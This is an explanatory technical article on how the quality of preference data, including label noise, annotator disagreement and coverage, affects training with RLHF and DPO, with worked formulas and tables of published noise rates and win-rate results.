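# How the quality of preference data affects stability, convergence and generalisation in RLHF and DPO

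## How do RLHF and DPO learn from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both tune a language model on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers apply them after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Comparisons help when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler route to the same goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with revisions up to November 2026,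 describes preference tuning as now one part of a model's tuning, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

One of Lambert's examples applies to both methods. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The first reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The second opens with sympathy, suggests a single practice run and a choice of one or two main points, and then tells the user to rest. If a labeller prefers the second, the prompt, the two replies and the label form a preference pair, with the warm reply as the chosen response and the blunt one as the rejected response. "Chosen" means only better than the alternative, so a model can still learn from the comparison when both replies are wrong or both are right. Many developers use a strong language model as the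 labeller instead of a person. The formulas below stay the same in that case, but the labelling mistakes may well differ.

### From the pair to a reward model

A label is a choice, and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

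$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1.2 gives 0.77, so the higher-scoring response should be preferred in about 77 of 100 comparisons. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability.

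Assuming a single score per response is convenient, but it rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. It also can't represent two groups of people who want different things. If nervous speakers prefer the warm reply and confident ones the blunt reply, the formula treats the split as random variation.

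RLHF fits these scores with a separate network, the reward model. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\phi$ the reward model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the pairs in the data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded label. With a score of 1.4 for the warm reply and 0.2 for the blunt one, the loss on this pair is 0.26. Had the labeller picked the blunt reply, the same scores would cost 1.46, and training would push them towards each other and eventually past.

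The pairs in such a dataset are often not independent of one another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe training InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later RLHF. They had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. Each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs, so misplacing one can mislabel up to eight pairs.

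### From the reward model to the policy

The labels have now done their work. In the next stage the policy, which is the language model in training, writes its own responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective is

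$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. In practice, the training code subtracts the penalty from each response's score. If the policy has become 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the warm reply, the log-ratio is 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2, which reduces a score of 1.4 to 1.2.

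The penalty exists because the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses and may score others inaccurately. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason and add that, without the penalty, the policy could shrink to a single high-scoring answer. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

So the presentation pair affects the policy only indirectly, through the reward model. The policy may never be trained on either reply. Instead, the labeller's judgement slightly raises the reward model's scores for sympathetic responses in general, including ones that nobody has compared, and the policy is trained on those scores.

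### The same pair in DPO

DPO drops the reward model by way of some algebra. The RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible text. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward. Write $\ell(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, with a star for the best policy and a subscript $\theta$ for the policy in training. Then

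$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels. What remains are two log-ratios that a computer can read off from the policy and the reference model. Putting them where the reward model's scores stood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_c) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_r)\big)\big]$$

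Each term $\beta\,\ell_\theta(y)$, or $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in full, is an implicit reward. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some steps the log-ratio is +2 for the warm reply and −3 for the blunt one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.474. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.5 means a 62% chance that the labeller prefers the warm reply. Because $\beta$ is small, even this mild preference corresponds to a large change in the policy, whose odds of writing the warm reply rather than the blunt one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, roughly 148.

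The gradient shows what one training step does. Writing $m$ for the margin,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r)\big)\big]$$

The reference model stays fixed, so a step against this gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the gradient. It is 0.5 at the start, about 0.378 in the example, 0.047 at a margin of 3, and 0.953 at a margin of −3. Pairs that the policy ranks against the label therefore get the largest weights, whether the policy or the label is wrong.

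RLHF applies its KL penalty to fresh samples from the policy, whereas DPO, as Song and colleagues stress, computes its log-ratios only on the fixed responses in the dataset.

### Four properties of preference data

Researchers classify data quality in several ways. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into heterogeneity (annotators who want different things), distinguishability (how much better the preferred response is) and noise (mistakes and inconsistencies). Four properties cover these three categories and somewhat more.

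Consistency is how far labels agree with one another and with the standard a study treats as correct. If ten people read the presentation pair and three pick the blunt reply, the labels are inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often labellers agreed with each other. The noise rate is the share of labels that contradict the standard. Labellers can agree perfectly and still contradict it, for example if all ten pick the longer of two answers even though it contains a factual error. Real noise rates depend heavily on the standard, as the next section discusses.

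Clarity is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. A warm reply paired with an insult is a clear pair, but a warm reply paired with a copy that changes one adjective is not. People tend to agree on which response in a clear pair is better, so an experiment that varies either clarity or label consistency easily varies the other by accident.

Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that the trained policy might produce. If every reply in the data is a few sentences of prose, the data do not cover a policy that has begun to answer with long numbered plans. Song and colleagues make this exact with the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

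$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the responses in the data came from. A response that the policy gives one time in five and the data source one time in ten thousand has a ratio of 2,000. A response that the source never produces makes the ratio infinite. Global coverage demands one limit on this ratio for every possible policy; local coverage demands it only for policies within a given KL distance of the reference model. The practical worry is easy to see in the DPO loss. It contains no term for a response that is missing from the pairs, so an excellent answer outside the data gets no direct push upwards, a point that Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put at the start of their analysis. Its probability can still drift, because all responses share the same network parameters.

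A label is calibrated when its certainty matches the rate at which people prefer the response. If 60 people in 100 prefer the warm reply, a soft label of 0.6 is calibrated, while a hard label, which records only the winner, overstates the preference. Collecting many hard labels for the same pair can correct this, since 60 one way and 40 the other carry the same information as the soft label, but a pair with only one label lacks that correction. Developers often collect more detail than they use. Lambert describes forms on which labellers mark their preference on an eight-step scale, from much better to much worse, which developers then reduce to a binary label before training the reward model.

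### A wrong label and a poor response

Studies call preference data "low quality" when its labels are wrong or when its responses are badly written, two faults that have little to do with each other. For example, a prompt from Lambert asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can build a pair for it without a labeller by asking a model for the poem once with the rule and once without, then marking the poem that obeys as chosen. The label is right even if the rejected poem is charming, because the prompt asked for the rule. Swapping the label would leave both texts unchanged but train the model to do the opposite of what the user wanted. If both poems were clumsy and only one followed the rule, the pair would have a correct label but bad writing.

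Pan and colleagues use "quality" to mean how well the chosen and rejected responses are written, while the survey by Liu and colleagues uses "noise" to mean annotation errors. In DPO, a wrong label reverses the direction of the update. If the label is right but the chosen response is poor, the update still moves the model away from a worse response, but towards text that nobody would want it to write. Relabelling fixes only the wrong labels. RLHF is less directly exposed to poor chosen responses, because the reward model only has to score them above the worse ones and the policy does not train on either.

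### Stability, convergence and generalisation

A training run is unstable if small, irrelevant changes alter its result, or if the model breaks down during training. The basic test is to repeat the run with different random seeds and see how much the results vary. Lambert distinguishes this variation from evaluation noise, which is the variation between repeated tests of the same finished model. More tests average out evaluation noise, but only more training runs reveal how much the results vary between runs. To detect collapse, he suggests watching benchmarks that tuning normally hardly changes, such as tests of general knowledge. A drop of 10 to 20 points on these usually means that something in the set-up is broken.

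A warning sign in DPO is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response's probability falls while the margin grows. The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5, and the same loss, as the +2 and −3 above, even though the warm reply now has only 37% of the probability it had under the reference model. Detecting displacement therefore requires logging the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately.

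Convergence speed is the number of training steps or samples a method needs to reach a given quality. For DPO, it can be measured in steps or preference pairs. For RLHF, a full count includes the preference pairs used to train the reward model and the responses the policy generates afterwards. Training loss is a poor measure of progress because raising a pair's margin from 0.5 to 3 cuts its loss from 0.474 to 0.049 without changing which response ranks first. In theoretical papers, including that of Song and colleagues, "convergence" also refers to whether training reaches the best policy at all.

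Generalisation is performance on material from outside the training data, and researchers test it on material that differs from that data to varying degrees. The closest test uses held-out preference pairs and measures how often the reward, explicit or implicit, is higher for the chosen response. In a harder test, the tuned model writes new responses, which a judge compares with another model's. The share of prompts on which the tuned model wins is its win rate. Researchers can also use judges who did not label the training data. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers for this purpose, and took their test prompts from customers who were absent from the training data. They also divided labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the fifth. The most distant test uses new kinds of prompts. Although more than 96% of their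 data was in English, Ouyang and colleagues tried the model on instructions in other languages and on questions about computer code.

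## How often are preference labels wrong or disputed?

Published noise rates for preference data mostly fall between 15% and 40%. Much of the spread arises because researchers have compared labels with different standards: expert judgements, other labellers' choices, majority votes and the output of other models. The figures also come from a handful of datasets that differ in who did the labelling.

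### The main datasets

Crowdworkers labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for helpful and harmless). They talked with a model, saw two responses at a time and picked the more helpful and honest one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and that Anthropic did not filter workers by how well their labels agreed with other people's. Reddit TL;DR also has human labels but covers only summarisation. Each item is a Reddit post with two candidate summaries, and *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports 93,000 items in the training split.

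The labels in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) come from GPT-4, which scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each of the 63,967 prompts, four models drawn from a pool of 17 wrote answers. Comparing the scores yields about 340,000 pairs.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series returned to human annotators. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, with at least three annotators per response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) added direct comparisons of the two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) collected 40,476 new pairs, including some on science, some on computer code and some in 13 non-English languages. It required relevant degrees, work experience or fluency for the specialist subsets and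 barred annotators from using language models.

MultiPref has only about 10,000 pairs, but four people judged each one. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) combines human and AI labelling. It collected 166,800 comparisons from people who could see GPT-4's suggestions and analysis. They judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately and also gave an overall preference.

### Wrong compared with what?

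Gao and colleagues present 19–37% as the share of noisy labels from crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The original study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), used 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, and counted them as experts. Pairs of labellers agreed on 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. The range therefore measures disagreement between people of the same kind, with no correct answer to check their labels against.

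The rate at which two labellers disagree can overstate how often each is wrong. If each errs independently at rate $e$ on a two-way choice, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs, so a disagreement rate of 19% implies an error rate of only about 11%. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, because two labellers who believe the same false claim choose the same wrong label.

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which implies a noise rate of about 37% if the researchers were always right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower estimate, based on ten reward models trained on the data in different orders. On about 25% of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the rejected response. Because the reward models were trained on the same labels they were used to check,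 the researchers also had GPT-4 relabel the validation set. GPT-4 matched the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the scores most strongly favoured the chosen response, and on 16.4% of the 500 where they most strongly favoured the rejected one. Where the score difference was near zero, it matched 54.4%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. These results support using the scores to rank pairs by how likely they are to be mislabelled, although GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites this study among others for its estimate that the noise in HH-RLHF is above 25%.

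Noise rates for AI labels and reward models are usually calculated by assuming that the human label is correct, but when the two differ, the human label may be the wrong one. Gao and colleagues list a noise rate of 34.8% for a reward model on WebGPT, a set of questions answered with web searches. This is 100% minus the 65.2% of human choices that the reward model of Cui and colleagues matched.

| Labels | Standard | Share that differs | Source |
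|---|---|---|---|
| Human, MT-Bench | Another human labeller | 19% without ties, 37% with | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
| Human, HH-RLHF | Anthropic's researchers | About 37% | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Human, HH-RLHF | Average of ten reward models | About 25% | Wang and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF*) |
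| GPT-4, MT-Bench | One human labeller | 15% without ties, 34% with | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
| GPT-4, mixed chat prompts | One human labeller | 40%, with ties | Cui and colleagues |
| GPT-4, mixed chat prompts | Majority of three people | 31%, with ties | Cui and colleagues |
| AI, Reddit TL;DR | Human labels | 22% | Gao and colleagues |
| AI, HH-RLHF | Human labels | About 28–30% | Gao and colleagues |
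| Reward models, Reddit TL;DR | Human labels | 21–27% | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward model, WebGPT | Human labels | 35% | Cui and colleagues |

The two rows on mixed chat prompts describe the same GPT-4 labels. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs, and GPT-4's apparent noise rate was nine percentage points lower when measured against the students' majority vote than against individual students. The students agreed on only 55–58% of the pairs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same effect in text classification, where using a human majority vote raised measured agreement with language models even though the models' answers had not changed. Majority voting removes differences in individual taste as well as individual mistakes.

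The rate of wrong or disputed labels also depends on the rubric. When *CourtGuard* (2026) judged PKU-SafeRLHF's responses under a different safety policy, some borderline labels flipped, typically on neutral factual passages that could still help someone do harm.

### What agreement figures leave out

Raw agreement includes lucky matches. Cohen's kappa removes them with

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

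where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. An agreement of 81% on a two-way choice, with chance at 50%, gives a kappa of 0.62. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of labellers. For the human judges of MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* (2025) computed a raw agreement of 82.7% but an alpha of only 0.478.

In recent studies, how often labellers agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *TaP* (2025), people choosing between two general-purpose responses agreed almost 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked only whether a response committed one named violation, and agreement was 88.9%. These studies used different people and texts, but *Safe RLHF* (2023) found a similar pattern within one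 project. Its crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

High agreement can also result from the labelling procedure. The groups of people who checked PKU-SafeRLHF agreed with one another on 84–88% of cases, but the annotators had seen GPT-4's advice, and Ji and colleagues sent back batches that failed inspection. AI labellers agree with each other even more often, above 90% of the time in *TaP*, but this isn't evidence of accuracy if they share a bias.

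Filtering has an even larger effect. The HelpSteer papers measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises opposite verdicts more than neighbouring ones. For the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, kappa was initially 0.465. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.706 with clearer guidelines, closer checks and the removal of outlying annotations, then to 0.791 by dropping the prompts with wide disagreement. They discarded about half of all annotations in the process. For the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after they kept the three closest verdicts per pair, removed the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. The 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was also measured after filtering. These figures show that the remaining labels are consistent, but not whether the discarded ones were mistakes.

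### A split opinion and a mistake

Suppose 70% of users would prefer the warm reply for the panicking speaker, 30% would prefer the blunt one, and every labeller reports their own preference correctly. With one label per pair, 30% of the labels on such pairs will favour the blunt reply. If noise is measured as disagreement with the majority, these accurate labels produce a noise rate of 30%.

If 70% of labellers prefer one reply and 30% prefer a blunt alternative, two labellers drawn at random agree $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. Labellers who all had the same preference but independently made mistakes 30% of the time would also agree 58% of the time, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish differences in preference from mistakes. A majority vote of three labellers would still choose the blunt reply about 22% of the time, whereas a soft label of 0.7 would preserve the 70/30 split.

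Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to separate the two by reading disputed pairs. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators chose opposite winners, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. The HelpSteer2 figure includes annotations that the published dataset omits. They sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

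| Class | Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
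| Refusal | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Error | False, broken or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disputes involve matters like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that individual preference explains most of them. One underspecified prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command line and waited for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the prompt.

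Annotators disagreed on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, and errors in the responses played a part in 24% of those disputes, so about 6% of all pairs had a dispute linked to an error. The equivalent figure for MultiPref is about 5%. Both are far below the usual noise rates, but they exclude pairs on which the annotators were unanimously wrong. The researchers also judged the causes themselves by reading the texts, and when three of them classified the same pairs independently, they did not always agree (kappa just under 0.6).

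### What a reward model does with a disputed pair

A reward model that had learned a 70/30 split between annotators would score the two responses about 0.85 apart, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a probability of 0.7. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The score gaps on disputed pairs were similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed.

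They also tested whether small gaps could at least flag the disputed pairs. The AUROC is the chance that a random disputed pair has a smaller gap than a random undisputed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on every label didn't help. Two larger published reward models did no better.

The text of the responses contains some of the missing information. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and trained it to match the full spread of annotators' judgements. It picked the preferred response as accurately as the ordinary models. Its AUROC for identifying disputed pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, a modest gain that is too small to identify them reliably.

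A language model acting as judge named a winner about as often on MultiPref's disputed pairs (73.8%) as on the pairs where people agreed (73.1%). When people were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Labels from such a judge look consistent because it resolves the dispute the same way each time.

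### How noise is distributed over pairs

Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ greatly in which labels are wrong. The simplest assumption is that labels are flipped at random, so each has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong. Im and Li call such data $\epsilon$-mislabelled. Under this assumption, $\epsilon = 0.2$ means that labellers prefer an insult to a helpful answer 20% of the time, the same error rate as for two near-identical answers.

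A second model makes noise grow as the responses become more alike. If $\Delta$ is the true score of the better response minus that of the worse one, the chance of a wrong label is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(-\Delta/\omega)$$

where a larger $\omega$ means more uncertain labellers. At $\omega = 1$, a gap of 2 produces 12% wrong labels and a gap of 0.2 produces 45%. This is also the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so what one paper counts as noise is the ordinary randomness that the reward-model loss already assumes. It may account for a good deal. In the simulations of Gao and colleagues, setting $\omega$ to about 1 produced noise of 20–25% on Reddit TL;DR and nearly 30% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, though the result depends on the scale of their gold reward model's scores. They also simulated the errors of an imperfect reward model by adding Gaussian noise to each response's score, which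 again mostly flips close pairs.

This pattern describes real labels better than random flips do. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. HH-RLHF contains both close and very unequal pairs. In one pair from *Secrets of RLHF*, the user wants a running routine and both responses only ask what kind. In another, the user asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other gives it.

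Noise can also vary between pairs with the same gap. If one pair contains a factual error that only a specialist would catch, labellers will get that pair wrong more often. Wang and colleagues argue that traditional methods for noisy labels suit preference data poorly because they ignore such differences. The order of the responses can also matter. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, which may partly reflect better models in second place. GPT-4 was far more sensitive to order on MT-Bench. When two very similar answers switched places, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.

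## How much do wrong labels harm a model trained with DPO?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, flipping 30% of the labels at random lowered the win rates of DPO-trained models by 3 to 16 points. Much of that variation seems to come from differences in how much the models could gain from the labels. An earlier study found that performance fell slightly at low noise rates and very steeply above 40%. Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than the same number of random ones.

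### What a flipped label does to the gradient

Suppose the policy already favours the warm reply in the pair about the presentation by a margin of 0.5. With a correct label, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. If the labeller clicked the wrong reply, the margin becomes −0.5 and the weight rises to 0.622. The update then points the wrong way and is 65% stronger than the correct one would have been.

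On a pair with a true margin of $m$, a wrong label produces a gradient $e^m$ times as large as a right one, or about 20 times as large at a margin of 3. A policy that already ranks most pairs correctly therefore gets much of its remaining gradient from pairs where it disagrees with the label, including the mislabelled ones.

To see the effect on a whole run, imagine many similar pairs, all with true margin $m$ and a share $\epsilon$ of wrong labels. The right labels push towards the better response with weight $\sigma(-m)$ and the wrong ones push back with weight $\sigma(m)$. The two weights add up to one, so the average push is

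$$(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \epsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \epsilon$$

At the start of training $m = 0$, and the average push is $\tfrac12(1-2\epsilon)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for clean labels. Random flips therefore multiply the signal by $1-2\epsilon$, which leaves 60% of it at a noise rate of 20% and 20% of it at a noise rate of 40%. As the margin grows, correctly labelled pairs get less weight and wrongly labelled pairs get more, until their pushes cancel at $m = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. That margin is 1.39 for 20% noise and 0.41 for 40%.

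The same factor governs how a preference shows up in the data. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label its own probability of being reliable. If that probability is $1-\epsilon$ for every label, their formula for the chance that the recorded label favours a given response becomes

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\epsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

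where $p$ is the chance without flips. With 20% flips, a preference that 80% of people share looks like one that 68% share.

Wrong labels don't change which response comes out ahead on average, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With unlimited data, DPO would still learn the right ranking, but with smaller margins. Real datasets are finite, so chance also matters. Among 100 similar pairs, if each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, the right labels outnumber the wrong ones by 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. At a 45% chance, the average lead falls to 10 with a standard deviation of about 10, and the wrong labels are in the majority roughly one time in seven.

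### A loss that steepens

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the harm from wrong labels under controlled conditions. They first fine-tuned their policy, the 770-million-parameter T5-Large, on example summaries for Reddit TL;DR or on preferred replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate eight responses to each prompt and grouped these into four pairs. To determine which response in each pair was truly better, they used a gold reward model, an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on the human comparisons.

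They corrupted up to 50% of these verdicts, using one kind of noise at a time: random flips, flips mostly on close pairs, or the mistakes of a reward model with Gaussian errors in its scores. After DPO training with $\beta = 0.5$, they used the gold reward model to compare the trained policy with the same policy before DPO, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. They repeated each experiment with five to ten random seeds.

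Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policy still beat its starting point more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won less than half the time, so training left the model worse than it was before.

The steepening fits the arithmetic above. Raising the noise from 0% to 10% removes a fifth of the average signal, which a dataset with more pairs than training needs can make up for, but raising it from 40% to 50% removes all the signal that is left.

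The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal rates. There was no significant difference even at low rates, where wrong labels on close pairs might be expected to do less harm because the two responses are nearly equally good. The similarity is less surprising near 50%, because noise that mostly affects close pairs has to spread to nearly all pairs to reach that rate. On TL;DR, the parameter for labeller uncertainty had to be raised from 0.9 for 20% wrong labels to 3.9 for 40%, at which even a sizeable difference in quality has little effect on the label.

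Stronger regularisation didn't help either. Raising $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, didn't offset the noise and sometimes lowered the win rate, for example with random flips on TL;DR. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly made results worse. The DPO gradient suggests why raising $\beta$ doesn't help. At the start of training, it scales every pair's contribution to the gradient equally, so the proportion that comes from wrong labels stays the same.

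The measured losses are probably larger than a developer would see, because the same gold reward model supplied the correct labels and scored the results. At 0% noise, the policy trained on exactly the preferences later used to evaluate it, and every flipped label was an error by that same standard.

### Smaller losses in later experiments

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested losses designed to resist noise and also trained ordinary DPO on flipped labels. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, with $\beta = 0.1$ and one pass over the data. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answer was more helpful than a reference response. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported a comparable test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs.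 A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared the model's answers with those of a copy trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

| Study | Data | Opponent | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Reference response | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Reference response | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
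| Luo and colleagues | UltraFeedback | DPO on unflipped labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |

The numbers are win rates in per cent. In the 2025 experiment, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by about five points on either dataset, far less than the 2024 study would suggest. In the 2026 results, the win rate falls faster, by about four points at each of the first two steps and seven at the third.

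The task doesn't explain why the decline was mild. The drop was almost the same on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which differ in content and in who labelled them, and Gao and colleagues found their steep curve on Anthropic's helpfulness data too.

Another candidate is the noise that real datasets contain before anyone adds more. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, who also injected flips, point out that the pairs they left alone can still contain annotation errors. If a share $a$ of labels is already wrong and an experimenter flips a random share $f$, some flips repair old mistakes, and the total becomes

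$$a + f - 2af$$

Errors already in the labels are unlikely to explain so small a loss. With those errors included, flipping 40% of the labels would leave more than 40% wrong, where the curve of Gao and colleagues is steepest. If 20% were wrong to begin with, for example, the total would be 44%.

The two UltraFeedback rows are easier to compare because their datasets and numbers of pairs are nearly identical. With 30% of the labels flipped, the win rate fell by 3.3 points in the 2025 experiment and 15.5 points in the 2026 one. Part of this gap could come from the choice of opponent, since a win rate near 50% moves more easily than one near 85%. Comparing the odds of winning largely removes that effect, but the results still differ widely, with the odds falling by about 13% in the 2025 experiment and by 47% in the 2026 one.

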